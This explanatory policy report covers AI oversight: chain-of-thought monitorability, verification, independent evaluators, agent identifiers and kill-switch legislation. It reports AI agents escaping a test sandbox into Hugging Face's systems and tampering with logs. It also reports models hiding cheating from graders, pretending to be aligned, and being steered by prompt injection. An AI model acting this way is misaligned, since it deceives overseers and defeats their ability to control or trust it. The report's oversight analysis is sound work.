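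Training can undermine that trust. During training, automated graders score a model's work, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If a grader deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The grader can't distinguish the two, so it rewards both. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a model trained with such a penalty kept cheating on coding tasks, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

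This is why OpenAI says its automated graders do not see the chain of thought. The policy removes the direct pressure, but some indirect pressure remains. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes the style of one can affect the other. Rewarding a model for using fewer words may also shorten its reasoning until an inspector can't follow it.

A model's reasoning can be incomplete even when nobody has deliberately penalised it. When Anthropic researchers put hints into test questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints in only about a quarter of the cases where it used them. In September 2026 OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model. Monitorability is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from evidence such as the model's reasoning. So hiding the reasoning from graders does not seem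 to be enough to keep it informative.

A legislature could require developers to preserve the reasoning and keep it away from graders, and inspectors could check compliance from the training code and records. Requiring the reasoning to be faithful would be much harder, because nobody can reliably measure faithfulness across all the tasks a model might do. Inspectors could treat a suspicious passage as good evidence of a problem, but finding none would be only weak evidence that there isn't one.

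### Is checking impossible in principle?

Some people argue that inspectors can never verify how an AI system will behave, and cite a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program does, not how its code is written. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of this kind, no single procedure can examine every possible program and always answer correctly whether the program has it. An example shows why:

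1. Suppose someone had a checker that could tell, for every program, whether it would ever print the word "attack".
2. Take any program P, and write a second program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "attack".
3. The second program prints the word only if P eventually finishes.
4. The checker could therefore tell whether any program P finishes, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do for every program.

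The theorem rules out a universal checker, but an inspector needs a verdict on only one system, and its engineers can design it to be easy to verify. Suppose a company's AI agent can pay suppliers only through a small program that rejects any transfer above £1,000. An engineer who doesn't understand the agent at all can still prove that it can't make a larger transfer, by showing that every payment has to pass that check.

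People have done this for much larger programs. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 contains about 8,700 lines of C code, and the project took roughly 20 person-years. A regulator could similarly reject any product that the developer submits without a proof. Computers can routinely check a finished proof, even one that took years to find. The regulator would reject some safe programs because nobody had found a proof for them, but Rice's theorem does not rule out such a policy.

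The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input and output, because someone could in principle run it on every possible input. But with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵³⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to test. The real obstacles to checking such a model are its size and the difficulty of stating precisely what it must not do.

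The payment program illustrates the second obstacle. An agent could make 1,000 transfers of £999 each without breaking the rule. The proof would still be correct, but it would not prove what the engineer needed to prove.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose a way to extend such proofs to the effects of AI systems. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is accurate. Where certainty is impossible, the verifier can instead prove an upper limit on the probability of harm.

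This is a research programme, and no developer has published such a proof for the general conduct of a frontier model. Successes so far are much smaller. In 2017, researchers at Stanford verified properties of experimental neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. They proved, for example, that one network would advise a strong right turn if another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. Each network had about 13,000 weights, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has more than 50 million times as many. Later tools can handle larger networks, but they mostly prove narrow properties, such as that tiny changes to an image will not change how the network labels it.

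The world model may be a bigger obstacle than even the size of the network. Engineers can describe the motion of two aircraft with a few equations, but nobody has equations for how a stranger will use advice about chemistry or how voters will react to a message. Proofs are therefore most promising for systems with a narrow job in a well-understood setting, and for software that AI writes. A company could have a model produce a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, then verify the proof with a small, trusted checker. Inspectors would still have to examine the specification, but they would not have to trust the model.

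### Who inspects the models?

For the foreseeable future, checking a frontier model will mostly depend on people examining evidence. Outsiders have done some of this work for several years. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. These arrangements often left the company in charge. For example, METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether attackers could make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b dangerous. METR made 17 recommendations, but its review was intentionally narrow, and under a nondisclosure agreement it needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account.

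In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's four conditions. Evaluators must have the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned with its developer's aims. They must also be financially and operationally independent of the company, have enough access, and be free to publish.

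Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
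| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, with some exceptions | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask to speak to others |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

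Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm. Von Arx points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

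thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that it does not meet Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an employee can normally talk to colleagues without prior approval. METR's own role at OpenAI is also narrower than the alignment assessment it had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones. Anthropic offers METR more, but most of its other evaluators have less freedom. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish.

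Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The physical arrangement is similar, but METR is at Anthropic by agreement, while a bank can't choose its examiners, who answer to a public authority.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not change this, because it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, and it provides for an outside auditor of their internal controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its new assessments as part of meeting its commitments under the accord.

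The federal government has little capacity to do the work itself. Its testing centre, CAISSI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give agencies access to some models for up to 30 days before release, but does not require it.

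States have gone further. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). California has so far concentrated on who may audit. In September 2026 it enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for certifying "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither will have much effect immediately. An order from Governor Gavin Newsom requires officials to publish the criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

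A report commissioned by California Governor Newsom and published on 18 November recommends compulsory independent checks. According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The report also recommends emergency shutdown powers. The legislature would have to pass new laws to carry out these recommendations.

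### Auditors who depend on the firms they audit

An auditor that a company chooses has a reason to keep the company happy, even if it takes no money. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. An auditor that criticises a company too harshly may lose the access it needs to do its job. A rule against owning shares in the company would not remove this pressure.

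California's report recommends that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those that lack independence or expertise. It also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own.

Good evidence for assigning auditors comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with factories that had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

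Part of that method would be hard to copy for AI. A second inspector can check a reading by putting another instrument in the same chimney, but two competent auditors could examine the same model and honestly disagree about whether it is likely to deceive its users. The state may also have few qualified auditors to assign if it rejects everyone who has recently worked for an AI company.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose keeping competition between auditors but changing what they compete to provide. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, license private regulators, and require companies to hire one. It would audit the regulators and could revoke the licence of any that failed to achieve those outcomes. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to encourage investment in better methods of checking AI, which they think governments are unlikely to develop themselves.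 Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer of these regulators, and Hadfield was one of the four experts who advised on California's report.

Their proposal is most convincing where outcomes are frequent enough to count, as with their example of fraudulent transactions that a bank's system approves. A private regulator that was too lenient would soon have a bad record. Catastrophes are too rare to expose a lenient regulator this way. If the companies under a strict regulator have a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those under a lenient one have a 1 percent chance, the chance of no catastrophe in five years is 99.5 percent under the strict regulator and 95 percent under the lenient one, so their records would probably look identical. A government would have to test the auditors more directly, for example by planting a hidden goal in a model, as Anthropic's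 researchers did, and recording which auditors found it.

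## How can AI agents be made identifiable and traceable?

Unlike an auditor visiting an AI company, a shop that receives an order from an AI agent may not know which model it is dealing with or who built it, because internet packets still don't carry the sender's identity and an agent can fill in a web form much as a person would. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) cite a July report by the network company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. If an agent orders goods and the payment fails, the shop needs to find a person or company to bill.

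### What an identifier could contain

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three tools for identifying and tracing agents. Identity binding links an agent to a legal person, such as its user or the company that runs it. A certificate records a claim about the agent, for example that it can't access certain tools. An agent ID is a unique label for one running copy of an agent, and it can include both the certificate and the link to the legal person.

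Each running copy of a model needs its own label because two customers can give the same model different instructions and tools, and just one of the copies might cause trouble. An agent can also copy itself or start helper agents, so the label should record where each copy came from. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that works both for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds and for those that exist for 20 years.

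The table combines the main fields from these two proposals.

| Field | Example | What it tells a shop or investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A random-looking number | Whether two requests came from the same agent |
| Operator | The company running the agent | Whom to contact if it malfunctions |
| Model | The underlying model and the tests it has passed | What the agent is built from |
| Responsible person | A customer's name, which a registry keeps private | Who answers for the agent's actions |
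| Permissions | Spend up to £200 on a printer today | Whether the agent may do what it is asking to do |
| Parent | The identifier of the agent that started it | Which other agents may be involved |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that permissions should be specific and expire after a set time, and that an agent should not be able to pass them to another agent.

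### One purchase from start to finish

Anyone could copy a plain label, so the agent also needs a digital signature, made with a private key and checked with a public one, as with chip licences.

Suppose Maria asks an agent to buy a printer for no more than £200. The steps below follow a design that Hadfield and colleagues published after a workshop in August 2026, with details added from a typical signature scheme.

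1. The operator registers the agent with an independent registry. The registry confirms who Maria is, stores the agent's public key, and issues an identifier that doesn't contain her name.
2. Maria approves a permission on her phone for one printer, costing at most £200, before midnight.
3. The agent finds a printer for £180. Its software adds the identifier, the time, the shop's web address and a random number to the order, then signs the whole message with the private key.
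4. The shop gets the public key from the registry and checks the signature. If someone has changed £180 to £18 along the way, the check fails. The random number stops anyone from submitting the same order twice, and the web address stops a dishonest shop from forwarding it to another.
5. The shop asks the registry whether the identifier is still valid. Because the order involves money, it also compares the price with Maria's permission.
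6. The bank checks the permission and pays. The shop and the operator both keep the signed order.
7. If there is a dispute, the shop takes the signed order to the registry, which discloses Maria's name only after a legal process.

A login would work the same way, except that the permission would cover access to an account. A shop could skip the checks for an agent that is only comparing prices.

The signature shows that someone with the private key sent this exact order, but not that Maria wanted it. If hidden instructions on a web page steered the agent towards a worse printer at £199, the order would still pass every check. The permission would limit her loss to £200, which is why the permissions matter as much as the name.

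Revoking an identifier also doesn't always take effect immediately. If a shop updates its list of revoked identifiers every ten minutes, an agent that places one order a second could place up to 600 more after the registry revokes its identifier. Checking every order with the registry avoids this delay, but it also reveals everything the agent buys to the registry.

### Who would run the registry?

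Chan and colleagues leave this open and suggest that online platforms could lead adoption, since they already check the identity of drivers and couriers. They also propose agent channels, which are separate website entrances for agents. If a harmful program started spreading between agents, the site could close that entrance without shutting out people. Agents would have a reason to use the separate entrance if it were faster than the ordinary site.

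Certificates can mislead. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often didn't check them, and a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. A certificate issued without proper checks can be worse than none, because it attracts the people who most need to look respectable.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, wants governments to require registration of AI agents, modeled on company law. A company has to register an address where people can deliver legal papers, so an injured customer doesn't have to track down its shareholders. A public record of agents could likewise give people harmed by an agent somewhere to deliver legal papers.

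She also wants developers to register frontier models. They would confidentially tell a national registry how much compute and data they used, how large the model is, what tests they ran and what risks they know about. They wouldn't have to meet a safety standard. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, much as employers do if they fail to check that someone may work in the country. The requirement would also cover foreign developers that want to sell in the country, and the government could halt lawful sales of a model by suspending its registration.

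Open-weight models are the weak point because people can download them without buying anything. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of a model it downloads for internal use, partly because she considers such models too small to count as frontier models. That reason is less persuasive now that the best open-weight models trail closed models by about four months.

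A third proposal, DNSid, builds on the internet's existing naming system. According to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*, it would tie each agent to a domain name with cryptographic proof. DNSid comes from Innovation Labs, part of a company that runs domain-name registries, and Vinton Cerf has joined its advisory council. Innovation Labs has submitted the design to the internet's main standards body and says it won't hold the registration data itself.

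Domain names are practical because every website can already look them up. But a domain name shows only that the agent's operator controls that name, and a fraudster can buy one for a few pounds. DNSid could help a shop recognise an agent it has dealt with before, but the shop would still need something like Hadfield's register to find someone to sue.

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes making registration attractive instead of compulsory. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier, and standard registration would also give the company using it some legal protection. Full registration would require a bond, money set aside to pay for any harm. By contrast, *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that the EU's register of AI systems records only that a system exists and who provides it.

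Some governments are considering going further by making agents legal persons that people can sue directly. Argentina's Congress is debating such a bill. Hadfield and colleagues point out that legal personhood could let people escape liability by shifting it to an agent. A court judgment against an agent with no money would be worthless, so any such law would need to require agents to have assets or insurance.

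### What the user can see

An identifier can show who is responsible for an agent, but that person can supervise the agent only if its software shows them what it is doing. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim et al., 2025) examined 22 agent systems and found six design patterns that a law could require.

| Pattern | What it offers the user | Main weakness |
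|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A step-by-step account of the work | The stated reasoning may not be the real reasoning |
| Transfer of control | A way to pause the agent or take over | Some actions may be half finished |
| Watch mode | The agent works on sensitive pages, such as a bank's, only under supervision | People stop paying attention |
| Custom rules | A choice of which actions need approval | Rules can be ambiguous, and the agent may nudge the user to approve |
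| Editable memory | A way to correct or delete what the agent has stored | Companies can bury the setting in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | A display of whether the agent's isolated workspace is still secure | Nobody has settled how to measure this |

Companies already have commercial reasons to provide some of these, so Feng and colleagues recommend starting with the ones companies neglect, such as showing whether the sandbox is secure. They also advise testing any rule on real users first, which is sensible because many people click through cookie notices without reading them. If Maria approves 50 requests a day without reading them, the record will show that she consented to each one, but not whether she understood it.

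### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on records and supervision, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can understand their limits, override their output and interrupt them. Most of these systems were due to comply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new deadline is 2 August 2028.

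Maria's shopping agent would probably not be high-risk, so neither article would apply. Article 12 also doesn't require an identifier that outsiders can check. A hospital and a supplier might log the same order without any shared label to connect their records.

The main concern in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) is that companies can't govern agents as they govern staff. An agent chooses its own methods, and the company using it often doesn't know what risks the developer found. Detailed logs can also prove that a company knew about a problem, so it has a reason to keep poor logs unless the law requires better ones.

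Reed and colleagues conclude that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions isn't enough, and that companies must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do. The small payment program described earlier, which rejects any transfer above £1,000, is one such restriction. If staff instead reviewed large payments every Friday, the money could be gone before they checked. The argument is strongest for actions that are hard to reverse. For work such as drafting reports, reviewing the result may be cheaper and just as safe.

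In the United States, members of both parties introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 15 September 2026. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling agents, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, complained of agents that "nobody can see them or verify who built them". Standards would help companies build compatible identifiers, but wouldn't by themselves oblige anyone to use them.

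### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these ideas. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but agents got out and entered Hugging Face's systems. The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and shows what people knew at each stage.

| Date | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have |
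| 27 June | An alert led security staff to the evaluation, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | Staff found that an internal service had been compromised and took it offline; the leaders of the response didn't grasp the importance of the messages |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible |
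| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

No identifier led Hugging Face to OpenAI as the source of the accidental attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says OpenAI found out about the attack when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

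Investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident could reconstruct what happened because OpenAI had kept the agents' reasoning, actions, outputs and messages to each other. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But noze also reports that 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Greenblatt (2026) says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to trick the program scoring their work. A log is therefore much better evidence if the agent can't write to it. For example, a separate system could record each action and immediately store a hash of it elsewhere.

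Giving each agent its own credential would have made tracing easier. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for an internal service, so no one could tell from the credential alone which agent had done what. Separate credentials probably wouldn't have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had removed the shared one from new work several days before the break-in.

A public agent ID would have helped Hugging Face only if the agents had presented it. They used credentials belonging to Hugging Face's own users, so checking those credentials would have pointed to other victims. Clark and Landau warned of this problem in attacks that pass through several computers. If Hugging Face had also required a signature from a registered agent, the credentials might not have been enough. But the agents could have posed as people or ordinary software, and they also exploited flaws in Hugging Face's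 systems.

Hadfield's proposed register of frontier models would probably have missed the main model involved, because it covers models that developers want to deploy in a country, and OpenAI never intended to release this one. Articles 12 and 14 of the AI Act wouldn't have applied either, even if they had been in force, because the Act exempts testing before a system reaches the market.

Visible reasoning could have made the biggest difference. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent wrote that its actions were "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized". Nobody acted on this in time. No person could have followed 1,200 agents, so an automated monitor would have had to flag such passages, and someone would have needed the authority to stop the test. OpenAI reports that the safeguards on its public products would have detected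 the activity, but it had switched some of them off to measure the models' full abilities.

The incident supports Reed and colleagues' view that policies aren't enough, but the agents also got past OpenAI's technical limits. Those limits need to be independent, so that breaking one doesn't defeat the rest. The alerts in May and June show that records are of little use without a rule about who must respond to them. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

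### Agents without identifiers

One objection is that only people who intend to follow the rules will register their agents. Someone planning a fraud can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it without an identifier.

Hadfield would require whoever deals with an agent to check that it is registered. A driver could remove a car's number plate, but the police would notice. Similarly, a fraudster could leave an agent unregistered, but it couldn't open an account if banks had to refuse unregistered agents. This works best where businesses already check people's identities, as banks do for new accounts, because an agent pretending to be human would still face a check. It works poorly on ordinary websites, where tests meant to tell people from software are unreliable.

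It also works poorly if checking is optional, as in the workshop's design. Honest shops would benefit from knowing whom they were dealing with, but fraudsters would choose shops that didn't check. Even compulsory checks could push some activity elsewhere. Hadfield and colleagues warn that an agent shut out of ordinary banking might turn to cryptocurrency, where nobody checks its identity and payments are hard to reverse.

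Identifiers are therefore useful for trade, where an agent needs someone else's cooperation, and for tracing accidents caused by agents whose owners follow the rules. They are much less useful against intruders, who act without permission.

### The people behind the agents

Identifiers could also expose the people who use agents. An agent that books medical appointments, contacts a lawyer and buys political books leaves a detailed record of its user's life. Chan and colleagues warn that a leak of this record could help criminals choose whom to target and plant hidden instructions on sites the agent often visits. Less anonymity could also discourage whistleblowers.

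The workshop's design reduces this risk by giving the agent a different "pairwise" identifier for each business it deals with. Two shops that compare records can't tell from the identifiers that they have the same customer. This does little to protect Maria when she orders a printer, because the shop needs her address to deliver it, but it would protect her if she sent an agent to read a support forum.

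The registry would still know who she was. Hadfield and colleagues suggest leaving the most sensitive data with a neutral third party that discloses it only through a legal process. This arrangement protects people only as well as the local courts do. China used Yahoo's records to help imprison Shi Tao, and a registry covering every agent would let such a government ask about all of them in one place.

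The safest way to protect people's records is not to collect them. A registry could delete old records linking agents to people after a fixed period, and if several registries competed, each would hold less data. Lawmakers could also require identification only for consequential actions, such as moving large sums or ordering dangerous biological material, and let agents browse anonymously. Some harm would then be untraceable, as it already is when people browse anonymously.

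## Can an advanced AI system be given a dependable off switch?

Tracing an agent to a company is useful in an emergency only if the company can then stop it. Emergency shutdown means halting a model's training or operation on demand, and the press and several bills call the mechanism for this a kill switch. The US government had no law designed for this in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*, two members of Congress who want such a law say the Commerce Department resorted to export controls because of the models' advanced hacking abilities.

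That order worked because Anthropic ran the models and obeyed. A dependable switch would also have to stop copies on other companies' machines and work even if the system interfered with it.

### What a shutdown has to reach

A widely used model runs in many places at once. The table lists what a shutdown would have to stop and roughly how long each item would take a developer that has prepared for it.

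| What has to stop | Who can stop it | How quickly | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | The developer or the data centre's operator | Minutes | Saved checkpoints, from which training can resume |
| The developer's own service | The developer | Seconds to minutes | Programs and text the model has already produced |
| Copies that cloud partners run | The partner, or the developer if it has remote control | Minutes with practice, otherwise hours or more | Any copy the developer has lost track of |
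| Running agents | Whoever supplies the model, or the agent's user | At the agent's next step | Programs, payments and other agents it has started |
| Fine-tuned versions | Whoever hosts them | Minutes, if the host has a list | Versions on customers' own machines |
| Stolen or published weights | Only the people running them | No reliable limit | Every copy that nobody finds |

Stopping a training run is simple, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and can't continue if enough of them stop. A developer that saves a checkpoint every hour loses at most an hour's work. But anyone who has the checkpoint can resume training or run the half-trained model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* reports that a bill before Congress would require a company to preserve the weights after a shutdown. Investigators could then study the fault, but someone would have to guard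 the weights.

Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run other developers' models in their own data centres and sell access to them. A developer that can't switch off those copies itself needs a contract that obliges the cloud company to do it, and a contact there who can be reached at any hour. California's November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes requiring developers to agree on shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

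An agent usually stops when its model is shut down, because its software relies on the model to determine each next step. But anything the agent has already started, such as a program on a rented server or a scheduled payment, will continue unless someone finds and cancels it separately. The agent's software may also be able to switch to another company's model and continue.

Customers often train a developer's model further on their own data. A developer that hosts these fine-tuned versions can stop them if it has recorded which model each one came from. Without those records, it might suspend the original and leave dozens of versions running with the same fault.

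According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. Controls on hosting companies or off-switches inside chips might disable some copies of stolen or published weights, but not all.

Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is also on phones and laptops, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down". This is a good objection to a switch for AI in general, but it applies less to a frontier model whose owner has never released the weights, because such a model needs a rack of data-centre chips and runs at a limited number of sites.

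Even a short delay can matter. Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as in the Hugging Face incident, each take one action every ten seconds. They would take 432,000 actions in the hour that officials might need to draft and deliver an order. A one-terabyte model takes about 80 seconds to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, so the weights could be copied elsewhere before the order arrived. People also have to know which model to stop. OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents, and a faster switch would not have helped it do so sooner.

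### The services that depend on the model

A shutdown also stops everything that customers have built on the model. A hospital that uses it to schedule operations has to schedule them by hand, and a shop may lose its customer service. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warned in ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt such work overnight. Smaller companies are at greater risk because they are more likely to depend on a single model.

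When a developer suspends a model, it could switch customers to an earlier version, which should fit on the chips the shutdown frees. The older version may do the job less well, though, and may have the same fault if both were trained similarly. Customers could instead move to a rival, but the rival would probably run out of capacity if millions of them switched at once.

A developer can often avoid a full shutdown by blocking one group of accounts, slowing the model down, or disabling a single ability, such as running code. If the danger came from agents that could run programs, for example, disabling that ability might not affect the hospital at all. But a partial measure works only if engineers have correctly identified the cause, which they may not be able to do in the first hour.

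Businesses also need a way to stop the agents they use. Kiteworks, a security software company, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79 percent of their organisations had no tested way of shutting down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60 percent it had forecast. Kiteworks sells products in this field, so it has an interest in the result, but the figure is high enough to suggest that many businesses would have to wait for the developer to act.

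### The bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which would have required the developer of a very large model to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting training. A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and any versions derived from it, but only those under the developer's control. A developer could therefore have published the model's weights without having to be able to shut down other people's copies.

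Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that it risked "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He also argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered.

Two years later, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, Newsom returned to the idea. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, gave officials until 16 November to advise on the feasibility and likely effect of several new rules. One would require frontier models to have a kill switch and an independent organisation to verify regularly that it worked. The order did not make any company install one, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California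 AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) points out.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress on 23 July. It would apply to a company that offers a model to others if training the model took more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices and the model earned at least $500 million in a year. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, so the bill would cover roughly the same models as the release rule discussed earlier. Its threshold would also go out of date in the same way.

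Covered companies would have to maintain the ability to refuse new requests, cut off users, reduce computing power, disable individual abilities, and shut the model down. The secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". According to Anadolu Agency, such incidents include a system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also count. The company would still carry out the order, so the government would not have a switch of its own.

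OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in two days before the sponsors introduced the bill, but the bill probably would not have applied to it. To count under the bill, an incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the break-in began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. The exemption lets companies provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting every result. Congress could keep that benefit by exempting only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment.

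The penalties may also be too small for the largest companies. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. That is severe for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, which earns about $1.4 million a day. But Anthropic's annual recurring revenue is above $65 billion, or about $178 million a day. If an order suspended models that earned half of that, obeying would cost Anthropic far more than the fine. A court order and the damage to its reputation would probably still make it comply, but a fine proportional to revenue would be more reliable.

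Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the bill for other reasons. He says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government is very unlikely to use such a law quickly enough to deal with cyber intrusions, and is more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety.

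He is probably right about speed if the government has to discover the problem itself. Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident, and officials might not know about it until then. But the duty to build the controls would help even if the government never issued an order, because the company could use them as soon as its own staff saw a problem. His worry about minimum standards is more serious, since a company could write a shutdown procedure and never practise it.

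A second proposal in Congress is the AI Emergency Button Act. ITPro reports that on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill of that name, and that Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced one in the House eight days later.

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. Democrats will control both chambers after that, but President Trump opposes binding rules on AI and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects at least 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. He sees some signs that kill switches could attract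 that much support, though he is less sure of this than about chip export controls.

### California's November proposal

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* goes further than the federal bill in several ways, as the table shows.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk that people will lose control |
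| Role of the company | Carries out the order | Acts first; the state steps in if the company can't or won't |
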